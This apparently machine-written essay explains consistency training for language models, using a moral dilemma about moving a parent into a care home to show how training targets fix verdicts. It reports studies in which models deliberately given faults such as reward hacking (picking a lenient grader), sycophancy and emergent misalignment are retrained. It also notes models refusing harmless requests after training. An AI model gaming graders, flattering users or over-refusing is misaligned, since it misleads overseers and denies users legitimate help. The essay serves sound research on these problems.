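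Two failures matter more for moral framing. Chua and colleagues tested whether training against hints also made the model steadier across paraphrases. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the spread of the model's answers in bits, where zero means that every paraphrase got the same answer. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as with fine-tuning on clean prompts alone. Training also barely changed the model's sensitivity to the order of two options. They note that the method has no clean prompt to use in that case, because the options have to come in some order.

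When Dana's case opens with two sentences on promises, the developer can delete them to get a clean version. The version her father tells has no clean counterpart, because every story has a narrator. If the developer chose Dana's account as the clean one, the model would be trained to judge her father's account as if she had told it.

The training reduced general accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on tasks that deliberately ask the model to repeat a user's mistake fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent. This is a small case of excessive invariance, because the model ignored information it should have used.

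Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the method on larger models. They stressed that using the model's own answers lets a developer generate new targets automatically after changing its guidelines or building a better model, while a stored set of answers goes out of date. When they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same questions, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. When they fine-tuned it on its own fresh answers, it scored 89.1 percent.

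The method assumes that the clean answer is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered out prompts on which the original model had behaved badly. A developer doing the same for moral questions would need some way to recognize a bad verdict, and would again face the lack of an answer key.

### Matching the model's internal states

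Irpan and colleagues also introduced *activation consistency training*, which works on the computation that precedes the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its activations. The method trains the model to produce nearly the same activations for the wrapped prompt as it originally produced for the clean one:

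loss = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg(h_θ₀,t,l(clean))‖²

Here h is the list of activations for token t after layer l. The parameters θ change during training, and θ₀ are their original values. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. "sg", for stop-gradient, marks the clean side as fixed, so training can only move the wrapped side toward it.

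The researchers first tried swapping in the clean activations by hand. The small Gemma 2 2B model normally avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 49 percent of wrapped questions. This rose to 86 percent when they replaced its activations at every layer with those from the clean prompt, but only to 65 percent when they did so at one layer. Activation consistency training is meant to make that replacement permanent.

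The method needs pairs of prompts that end in the same tokens, but it doesn't need written answers. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model rarely have. Irpan and colleagues compared only the shared ending of each pair, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. Two prompts share a long ending if they differ only in a hint placed before the question, but two paraphrases of Dana's case may share only a few final tokens. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat what to match as an open question and add versions that match other internal quantities, such as how strongly each token attends to earlier ones.

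The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user. The control had no consistency training.

| Model | Control | Clean answer as target | Clean activations as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
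| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved on sycophancy by about 10 to 15 points with either method, which supports Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the two work equally well. But for Gemini, the strongest of the five models, matching activations made no clear difference to sycophancy, while matching the clean answer helped by about three points. With activation matching, Gemini's accuracy without hints also fell from 90.3 to 87.8 percent. Gemini had less room to improve. The researchers also ran it with its reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

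A third method in the same experiments, direct preference optimization, trained the model toward its answer to the clean prompt and away from its answer to the wrapped one. It worked best of all on the smallest model, but it made Gemini more sycophantic, so that Gemini avoided the suggested answer only 73.0 percent of the time. The other methods don't guarantee improvement either. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani found that matching activations increased sycophancy in a test model deliberately made sycophantic. Both methods in the table also made models better at declining harmful requests, but sometimes made them refuse more harmless ones.

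### Penalties on disagreement and majority votes

When a framing has no clean version, a developer can treat all the wordings equally. One approach penalizes differences between the probabilities that the model gives each answer under different wordings. If the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, the penalty shrinks as those numbers approach each other. A common measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written KL(a ‖ b), which is zero when the distributions a and b are identical and grows as b becomes a worse approximation of a. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is a symmetric variant that measures how far several distributions are from their average.

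Such a penalty has no target of its own. In an earlier method called swarm distillation, every wording acts as both teacher and student, which pulls all of them toward the average, including the ones that were wrong. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replaced the average with a vote. Their method asks a question in V different wordings and counts the answers. If more than half agree on an answer c*, the model trains on c* as if it were the correct label for all of them, with the loss

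−(1/V) · Σ log p(c* | x_v)

where x_v is the question in wording v and the sum runs over all V wordings. Further terms pull the dissenting and less confident wordings toward the average distribution of the most confident majority voters, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and pull those confident voters toward each other, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

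Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 11 sets of language questions, with 4 to 15 wordings of each question. On average, the chance that two wordings got the same answer rose from 66.9 to 78.5 percent, and the F1 score, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 100, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority label alone improved agreement by as much and F1 by 8.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the majority vote. Swarm distillation slightly reduced agreement.

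The majority answer was not always reliable. On three of the sets, the model's F1 score started low and varied widely with the wording, and training left it about the same or slightly lower. On one of these sets, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised agreement from 85.0 to 87.0 percent but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0, a drop the developer could not have detected without an answer key.

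The method doesn't need labels, but it does need several good wordings of every question and a fixed list of possible answers. The main loss also doesn't reflect how close the vote was. If eight of fifteen wordings of Dana's case get "permissible" and seven get "wrong", the main loss labels all fifteen "permissible", just as it would after a unanimous vote. Duplicate wordings each count as a vote too, so a developer who happened to write most of the wordings from Dana's side would give her side more votes.

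Training on varied wordings seems to carry over to new ones. The model trained on some of the wordings in four of the sets, and it generally became more consistent on wordings it had not seen. Chua and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained only on hints, which suggests that developers have to train on the kind of variation whose effect they want to remove.

### Scoring the model's fresh answers

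A weakness of fine-tuning on saved answers is that the model practices continuing text it wrote in response to the clean prompt, but when a user sends a wrapped prompt, it has to continue text it wrote under the influence of the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models trained on saved answers tend to memorize the surface form of those answers. Their method instead has the model write a new answer at every training step and corrects that answer. It is called "on-policy" because the model learns from what it currently does.

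The method starts with two copies of the same model. A student copy sees the wrapped prompt and writes an answer. A frozen teacher copy sees the clean prompt and estimates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training reduces the difference

δ_t = log p_student(y_t | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log p_teacher(y_t | earlier tokens, clean prompt)

averaged over the student's answers, where y_t is the token at position t. Suppose that the wrapped prompt stresses Dana's promise and the student's answer contains the word "betrayal". If the student gave that word a probability of 0.20 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, δ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the word less likely. Where the two copies agree, δ is zero.

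Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions, one version with a user's wrong suggestion and one without. On new questions, the models chose the suggested answer 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on clean answers, and 8.1 percent after on-policy training. After on-policy training, the models chose the same wrong answers only 1 to 3 percentage points more often with the suggestion than without it, so most of the 8.1 percent was no longer due to the suggestion.

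The on-policy versions also kept more of their other abilities. Ordinary consistency fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. On-policy training takes more computing time, because each step requires new answers from the student and a pass through the teacher. Like the earlier clean-prompt methods, it depends on a prompt that reliably brings out good behavior. Han and colleagues compared it only with other consistency training, so whether it works better than ordinary reinforcement learning is still unknown.

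Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, use reinforcement learning to match how often a behavior occurs. For each prompt x, the model writes N answers, and a classifier T marks each one 1 if it shows the behavior, such as choosing the suggested option, and 0 if it does not. The average of these marks is the rate p_x. With p_ref as the rate on the clean prompt, each answer y to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

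r = −(p_x − p_ref) · (T(x, y) − p_x)

If the model picks the suggested option 40 percent of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5 percent of the time on the clean one, an answer that follows the suggestion gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and an answer that resists it gets +0.14. Both rewards are zero once the rates match, even if both rates are 70 percent. In Dana's case, with "permissible" as the behavior, this training would remove the effect of framing without forcing an uncertain model to choose a side.

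The method also lets the rest of the answer vary, including the reasoning. The developer can set the target to the average rate across all the framings, the lowest rate, or any other combination, so the method does not need a clean prompt. This makes it better suited to changes of narrator, although the developer has to justify the chosen combination.

Imran and colleagues used only 64 questions for rate matching, and found that fine-tuning on clean answers needed about 2,000 questions to have a significant effect. But their model had to write more than 16,000 answers for rate matching, 128 for each of two prompts per question. Rate matching reduced the effect of the cue used in training less than fine-tuning did. On five other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B, but only rate matching helped gpt-oss-20b.

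### Which methods have been tried on moral verdicts

The sycophancy experiments by Chua, Irpan, Han, Imran and their colleagues all used multiple-choice questions with known answers. A few of the 57 subjects in MMLU concern ethics, but those questions also have an answer key. The other experiments by Irpan and Han dealt with refusals and safety warnings. Hejabi and colleagues used tests of language understanding, and Pinneri and Louizos used judgments about harmful text. These studies show that training can make answers more consistent, but not how it affects verdicts on which thoughtful people disagree.

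In January 2026, Elkins and Chun listed techniques that researchers still had to develop and evaluate. Two of them, consensus across framings and fine-tuning on negated sentences, are obvious candidates for moral questions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did train a model on moral questions, using reinforcement learning in which the model judged its own moral arguments. The trained model was more consistent under reordering, but four well-chosen examples in the prompt achieved about as much without training.

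The other methods differ in the relations they can express, so applying them to Dana's case would take some care. Flip-Flop Consistency can handle negation if the developer translates the answers along with the question, so that "yes, it is permissible" and "no, it is not impermissible" count as the same vote. Matching activations is a poor choice for negation because it pulls the model toward the same internal state just before it answers each question, even though one calls for "yes" and the other for "no".

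The version in which Dana's father tells her to do whatever is safest needs a different kind of training, because his remark should be able to change the verdict. The general formula allows for this, since φ can penalize a verdict that moves toward "wrong" after he releases her from the promise. Hejabi and colleagues also describe an earlier method that makes a model's internal states more similar for paraphrases and less similar for inputs that need different answers. Training only on prompts that should get the same verdict does not teach the model to detect when the facts have changed.

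## Which verdict the training makes permanent

If training rewards only agreement across wordings, a model can earn a perfect score whether it calls Dana's move permissible or wrong. With two possible verdicts per case, N cases allow 2ᴺ consistent sets of verdicts, which is more than a million for 20 cases. Adding negated questions doesn't reduce that number, because a model can answer them consistently with either verdict. Rules that link different cases would exclude some of the sets, but those rules have to come from somebody's view of which facts matter.

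The verdicts a model ends up with depend on its earlier leanings and on how the developer sets the target answer. Developers often make that choice for technical reasons. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods strengthen good behavior the model already shows but don't teach it new good behavior.

### One model, three narrators

Suppose Dana, a neighbor and Dana's father each tell the story of the care home, and the developer has made sure all three report the same facts. Before training, the model calls the move permissible with probability 0.9 when Dana tells the story, 0.6 when the neighbor does, and 0.3 when Dana's father does. The developer wants one answer for all three versions and could set the target in several ways.

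| How the developer sets the target | Target probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|
| Average of the three probabilities | 0.60 |
| Normalized geometric mean | 0.64 |
| Nearest distribution in which the three answers always agree | 0.85 |
| Majority vote across the versions | 1 |
| Dana's version as the clean prompt | 0.90 |
| Her father's version as the clean prompt | 0.30 |
| Her father's version as the clean prompt, saving only the likeliest answer | 0 |

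For the geometric mean, the developer multiplies the three probabilities of "permissible" and takes the cube root, which gives 0.545. The same calculation for "wrong" gives 0.304. Dividing each by their sum, so that they add up to 1, gives "permissible" a probability of 0.64. A developer can end up with either mean without having thought about it. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's answer distributions under the three versions, the single distribution m that minimizes the total of KL(pᵢ ‖ m) is the ordinary average. The distribution that minimizes the total of KL(m ‖ pᵢ) is the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.

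The figure of 0.85 comes from another method that Pres and colleagues describe for enforcing consistency. It pulls the model toward the closest distribution in which all three versions get the same answer. If the model answers each version independently, it says "permissible" to all three with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 and "wrong" to all three with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.028. The method discards mixed answers, so "permissible" gets 0.162 out of the remaining 0.190, or about 0.85. If the developer repeats the procedure after the model has reached 0.85 on every version, the new target is above 0.99.

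If the model is trained on the majority vote, its answer to every wording becomes that Dana may move her father, but if it is trained on the likeliest answer to the father's version, its answer becomes that she may not. Both models have a flip rate of zero, and their verdicts differ because of the training target, not the facts of the case. Someone who picks the father's version as the clean prompt, perhaps because it is the shortest, therefore also picks the moral verdict without noticing.

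Even when all versions count equally, the verdict can still depend on how they are combined. If the three probabilities of "permissible" were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, their average would be 0.57, which favors "permissible", but a majority vote would favor "wrong" because two of the three are below 0.5. The methods disagree because the vote ignores how strongly the model leans under each version.

The result of a vote can also depend on luck. With the original probabilities, a developer who draws one answer per version will get a majority for "permissible" about two times in three. Otherwise, the majority is for "wrong", and training makes that verdict permanent. Drawing many answers per version nearly eliminates this risk but takes more computing time.

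### Stable verdicts and stable uncertainty

Some of these targets make the model give the same verdict whoever tells the story, and others make only its degree of uncertainty the same. A model trained to match the average says "permissible" 60 percent of the time for every narrator, so it still has no settled verdict, while a model trained to match the majority vote always says "permissible."

The raw flip rate hides this difference because it includes the noise floor. Before training, answers to two different versions of a question disagree 54 percent of the time on average. After training to the average, they still disagree 48 percent of the time, entirely because of noise. After training to the majority, they never disagree. A developer who judges by the raw flip rate will conclude that training to the average barely worked and that training to the majority worked perfectly.

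Turning a 60 percent lean into certainty may be what the developer wants when a case has a clear answer, but on an open question it makes the model give the same verdict every time on the basis of a slight lean. Before training, anyone who asked the model about Dana several times could see that it was undecided. Afterwards, its answers are as uniform as its answers about an obvious wrong, and asking again will not reveal that the case was ever close. Everyone who asks also gets the same answer to a question on which thoughtful people disagree.

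Keeping the 60 percent is not a good way to give advice either, since the verdict each user gets then depends on chance. A developer who wants a model to consistently call an open question open has to include "open" among the possible verdicts and check that the model doesn't use it for easy cases.

Developers could also leave close cases out of the training. Flip-Flop Consistency skips questions without a majority, but with two possible verdicts and an odd number of wordings there is always a majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, proposes a stricter rule, which labels an answer as correct only if the model's answers are sharply concentrated on it and well separated from the alternatives. This rule would probably exclude Dana's case. When no answer qualifies, the method instead marks some answers as mistaken and trains the model on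 those labels. A developer who used the method for yes-or-no verdicts would have to remove that step, because marking "wrong" as mistaken amounts to endorsing "permissible".

### When following the majority reduces error

Suppose that each case in some set has a right verdict, by whatever standard one accepts, and that there are only two possible verdicts. Let s be the share of the model's answers that give the majority verdict, somewhere above one half and below 1. Let q be the probability that the majority verdict is right. Before training, an answer is wrong if it departs from a right majority or joins a wrong one, so the expected error is

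q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

After majority training every answer gives the majority verdict, and the expected error is 1 − q. Subtracting the second from the first gives the improvement:

(1 − s)(2q − 1)

Since s is below 1, this is positive exactly when q is above one half. If the majority has 60 percent of the answers and is right in 80 percent of cases, training cuts the error from 44 to 20 percent. If the majority is right in only 40 percent of cases, the error grows from 52 to 60 percent. Because of the factor 1 − s, training changes the error little when the model's answers were already nearly unanimous.

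Training also changes how the mistakes are distributed. In the favorable example, 44 percent of answers were wrong before training, but they were spread over all the cases, so on any given case some users got the right verdict. After training, every user gets the wrong verdict on the same fifth of the cases. The mistakes are fewer but harder to find, because asking again or rewording the question no longer produces a different answer that might make someone suspicious.

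Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same problem for models that practice on unlabeled questions and treat their own majority answer as correct. They separate two sources of error. The sampled majority may differ from the answer the model really favors, or the favored answer may itself be wrong. Let ρ be the probability that a single answer is right, and m the number of answers in the vote. With two possible answers, the chance that the vote misses the model's favored answer is at most

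exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, whether ρ is above or below one half. More votes therefore make the label more likely to match the model's usual answer, even when that answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that detecting when the model is usually wrong generally requires outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

Their experiments, on mathematics and science questions, show both outcomes. They ran a standard majority-vote method on five small models and six sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and in the other three the training collapsed before it finished. The majority is evidently worth following in many cases, but the same model can gain on one set of questions and lose badly on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved from 50.7 to 62.3 percent on one set of mathematics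 problems and fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on another.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. Training rewards responses that match it, so it gets a larger share of the next vote. The study also found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. If the same is true of moral questions, q will be lowest on contested cases, where verdicts vary most with the framing and training has the most variation to remove.

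The calculation treats each case separately, but training adjusts parameters that all cases share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the effect of this sharing with five models and many mathematics problems. When a model trained on a large batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems were labeled with a wrong majority answer, and the training step still made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them. The updates from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely canceled out, while those from right labels reinforced each other.

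On this account, the effect of mistaken labels depends on whether the mistakes are related. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30 percent of correct labels at random, the direction of training stayed the same, but it changed when they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length. They expect self-generated labels to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions, or where a model returns to the same problems until the errors build up. Even in their favorable setting, a model trained on the correct answers did better than one trained on self-generated labels.

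A model whose moral mistakes were unrelated could thus improve even if many of the majority verdicts were wrong. But several known biases in moral verdicts are more like the common rule than the random reversals. A preference for the word "no", like the one Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, skews verdicts in the same direction in case after case, as does a tendency to side with whoever tells the story. A large and varied training set would not cancel such errors.

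### Consistency as a sign of knowledge

Researchers once hoped that consistency could reveal what a model knows, even without an answer key. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and produces two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A *probe*, a small formula that reads the model's activations, gives each text a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

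[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by giving every text 0.5. The hope was that, apart from truth, few features inside a model would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h has zero loss, because the two values always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to sort the questions into two groups in any desired way without changing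 its loss, provided the loss treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. The change replaces p with 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one.

The theorems show that such probes could exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave movie reviews to the language model Chinchilla and looked for a probe that could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. The method did well with ordinary prompts. They then ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to detect perfectly which word was there.

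A more realistic version added a character called Alice, described in the prompt as an expert everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. The researchers note that the probes may instead have registered only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text. Either way, the method found something consistent that was not the answer to the question. A probe trained on labeled examples worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still there.

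These results concern probes that read a model, and training a model's own verdicts is a different procedure, but the logical gap is the same. A model can pass every test of paraphrase, option order and negation whether it condemns acts exactly when they break a promise or exactly when they would upset a relative. In the experiments, the probes usually found the feature that was most prominent in the activations. Similarly, consistency training probably makes permanent whatever behavior was most stable in the model beforehand.

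### Models that began with a known fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests this directly. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave open models a fault, applied consistency training, and measured whether the fault grew or shrank. They made 108 such models from seven originals with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. There were four kinds of fault:

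- *Reward hacking*, where a model exploits loopholes in how its work is graded, for example by choosing a lenient grader.
- *Emergent misalignment*, where training on risky financial advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too.
- A *spurious correlation*, where a model rates restaurant reviews as positive because they mention the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, where a model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

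Of these, emergent misalignment is the closest to a moral verdict, though it isn't one as such. To measure it, another model graded how well replies fitted human values when the model was asked open questions, such as what to do about a husband you've had enough of.

The study compared seven methods. Five had the faulty model produce new training answers without human labels:

- One drew three answers and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.
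- One generated candidates in three different ways and let a separate ranking model choose.
- One kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in another format.
- One had the model revise its own draft.
- One had the model grade its own answer and trained on the answer with the grade attached.

The other two were the clean-prompt methods, with either the clean answer or the clean activations as the target.

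#### What selection by score should do

Before the experiments, Africa and Mani worked out what should happen when a method draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a randomly drawn one, and drawing more candidates cannot lower that probability. If η never rises with the score, selection does no harm and may help. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection favors whatever high-scoring answers have in common. For example, if a model is most confident when it agrees with the narrator, keeping its most confident answers will favor the narrator.

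In practice, η was nearly flat for most of the combinations tested, usually varying by less than 10 percentage points, so selection should have made little difference. Yet the faults often changed a great deal, and on reward hacking a version without selection did about as well as versions that chose among up to 16 candidates. Something other than selection evidently caused much of the change.

#### Which faults grew

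The table's second column covers all seven methods. The last two columns give the average change in how often the fault occurs, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each clean-prompt method.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it | Clean answer as target | Clean activations as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
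| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The paper reports 602 runs, but these totals add up to 682. The smaller number seems to include only half of the 160 runs with the clean-prompt methods.

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became less common, while sycophancy usually became more common. The share of faulty answers at the start doesn't explain the difference. Sycophancy began at 78 percent on average and reward hacking at 76 percent, so if training simply reinforced the majority behavior, both should have grown. Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how uniform the behavior is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The training answers produced by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking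 as on sycophancy.

The large changes from the two clean-prompt methods call for some caution, because the models trained with them scored only 26 and 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52 percent. Some of the fall in reward hacking may therefore reflect a general loss of ability. The same loss could have raised sycophancy, since a model that cannot work out the greatest common divisor of two numbers can hardly correct a user who gets it wrong.

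The rise in sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Across the five methods that generate new answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the original Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text before the researchers gave it the fault. In the version that Meta had already trained as an assistant, it fell by an average of 0.2 points. The second result is more relevant to chatbots, because nearly all of them are models already trained as assistants, though some developers may apply consistency training at an earlier stage.

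The effects also varied with model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These figures are exploratory because there was only one run for each combination of model and method, but they still make it risky to predict the effect on a leading system from experiments on small models.

#### Separating selection from self-training

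All five answer-generating methods train a model on text that is mostly its own, which might change its behavior even without a consistency requirement. As a control, Africa and Mani had four of the models write the single most likely answer to each prompt and trained them on it, with no scoring, comparison or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent, about as often as with most of the consistency methods. So much of the benefit seems to come from training a model on its own text alone.

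Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average in the control, whereas four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the rise. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Sycophancy fell in only 30 percent of the control runs, close to the 25 percent across all methods, and in direct comparisons only one method differed significantly from the control. The control also used the most likely answer, whereas most of the other methods sampled at random. And if the score is a poor indicator of whether an answer is faulty, it is unclear how choosing by score could raise sycophancy so much.

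More broadly, they attribute the effect to a shift in the training distribution. The generated answers as a whole differ in style, format and content from what the model would normally write, and the model moves toward them whether or not anyone selects among candidates. As evidence, they cite their finding that the source of the answers mattered more than their quality. Replacing half of the training answers with ones from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction in reward hacking, while using answers from another 8-billion-parameter model made the reduction larger. They consider the full causal explanation an open problem.

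#### Why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite

The same two clean-prompt methods made ordinary Gemma models less sycophantic in experiments by Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani attribute the different results to how the models behaved on clean prompts, which training used as its target. Irpan's team began with normally trained models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, so training spread good answers to the wrapped prompts. The models made to be sycophantic were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training spread sycophantic answers.

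This fits the example of the three narrators, in which the choice of clean prompt determined the final verdict, but it may not be the whole explanation. In Africa and Mani's printed example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the answer seems unlikely to be sycophantic. The loss of general ability is another possible cause, since Irpan's models kept nearly all of theirs.

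Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing for them again afterwards. For moral verdicts, a developer can also inspect the training target. If the method saves the model's answers to Dana's version of the story, the developer can read them before training and consider whether a model that gave everyone those answers would treat her father's side fairly.

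## When agreement between answers is evidence that they are right

Suppose ten wordings of Dana's question all have the same correct answer, and a model answers "permissible" to seven of them and "wrong" to three. The disagreement shows that at least three of the answers are mistaken. If the model answers "permissible" all ten times, the answers are either all right or all mistaken, and the same reasoning doesn't show which.

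People treat agreement as a sign of truth, and they are often right. A detective becomes more confident when several witnesses name the same man. Whether a developer can reason this way about a model's answers depends on why the witnesses' agreement is convincing.

### Agreeing witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but the witnesses could have told a great many false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all told the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Laurence BonJour took up the example in 1985 and argued, as Lewis had denied, that agreement between independent witnesses can make a story credible even when no single report has any credibility of its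 own.

Lewis was right on the usual definitions of credibility and independence. Michael Huemer argued for his side in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. A report has no credibility of its own if the witness is equally likely to make it whether A is true or false, so that P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not A), and likewise for E₂. The reports are independent if, once we know whether A is true, learning of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability of getting both is then the product of their separate probabilities. That product is the same whether A is true or false, so hearing both reports does not change the probability of A.

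If two reports of A are independent and each is even slightly credible, together they support A more than either does alone. Agreement can therefore strengthen reports only if they already have some credibility. Huemer later preferred other definitions of credibility and independence. Under those definitions, agreement can make reports that are worthless on their own count as evidence, but he did not show that it must.

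Claims that differ from one another raise a separate difficulty. In the 1990s, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out that an extra detail can make a story more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole, because the detail is one more thing that could be false. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, later proved that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more probable, even when all else is equal. So a model whose verdicts on hundreds of different cases fit together well may still be wrong about many of them. When a model gives several answers to one question, the strength of their agreement as evidence depends on whether each answer is credible and whether the answers are independent.

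### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose each answer is 70 percent reliable. If it is permissible for Dana to move her father, the model says so with probability 0.7, and if it is not, the model still says so with probability 0.3. An overseer who starts with even odds should multiply them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, on hearing "permissible" once. Five independent answers of "permissible" give

(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69

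so the odds become about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 percent. If training has made the five answers copies of one, the other four add nothing. The odds are then 7 to 3, or 70 percent.

The result depends just as much on how reliable each answer is. If each is right half the time, five matching answers leave the odds even. If each is right 40 percent of the time, and five independent answers all say "permissible", the move is more than seven times as likely to be wrong as permissible.

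An overseer will seldom know for certain whether the answers are independent. The table shows how strong the evidence from five matching answers is for someone who thinks there is some chance that all five are copies of one answer, and that otherwise they are fully independent.

| Chance that the answers are copies | Odds that the verdict is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
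| 1% | 32 to 1 | 97.0% |
| 10% | 6.9 to 1 | 87.3% |
| 50% | 2.9 to 1 | 74.2% |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 70.0% |

Even a one in a hundred chance that five matching answers were copied halves the odds that they are right. This is because five independent answers would very rarely all be wrong, so if five matching answers are wrong, copying is the more likely explanation.

Lewis's argument also applies poorly to moral questions because they usually have so few possible verdicts. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses the example of a crime with ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of being guilty. Suppose two independent witnesses are each 70 percent reliable and their mistakes fall evenly on the other suspects. If both name the same suspect, the odds that he did it rise from 1:9 to 49:1. Two independent, equally reliable answers to a yes-or-no question raise even odds only to about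 5:1, because any two mistaken answers agree when there are just two possible verdicts.

### How independent a model's answers are before training

A model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent in the sense that Lewis's argument needs. When someone asks the question five times in separate conversations, each answer is a new random draw that doesn't affect the others, but all five are shaped by any leaning the model has on that question. One answer of "permissible" is a sign that the model leans that way, which makes "permissible" more likely the next time whether or not the verdict is right.

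As with a majority vote, asking more often only measures more precisely which verdict the model favors. If the verdicts it favors on such questions are right 80 percent of the time, the odds that a favored verdict is right should level off near 4 to 1, no matter how many answers the model gives.

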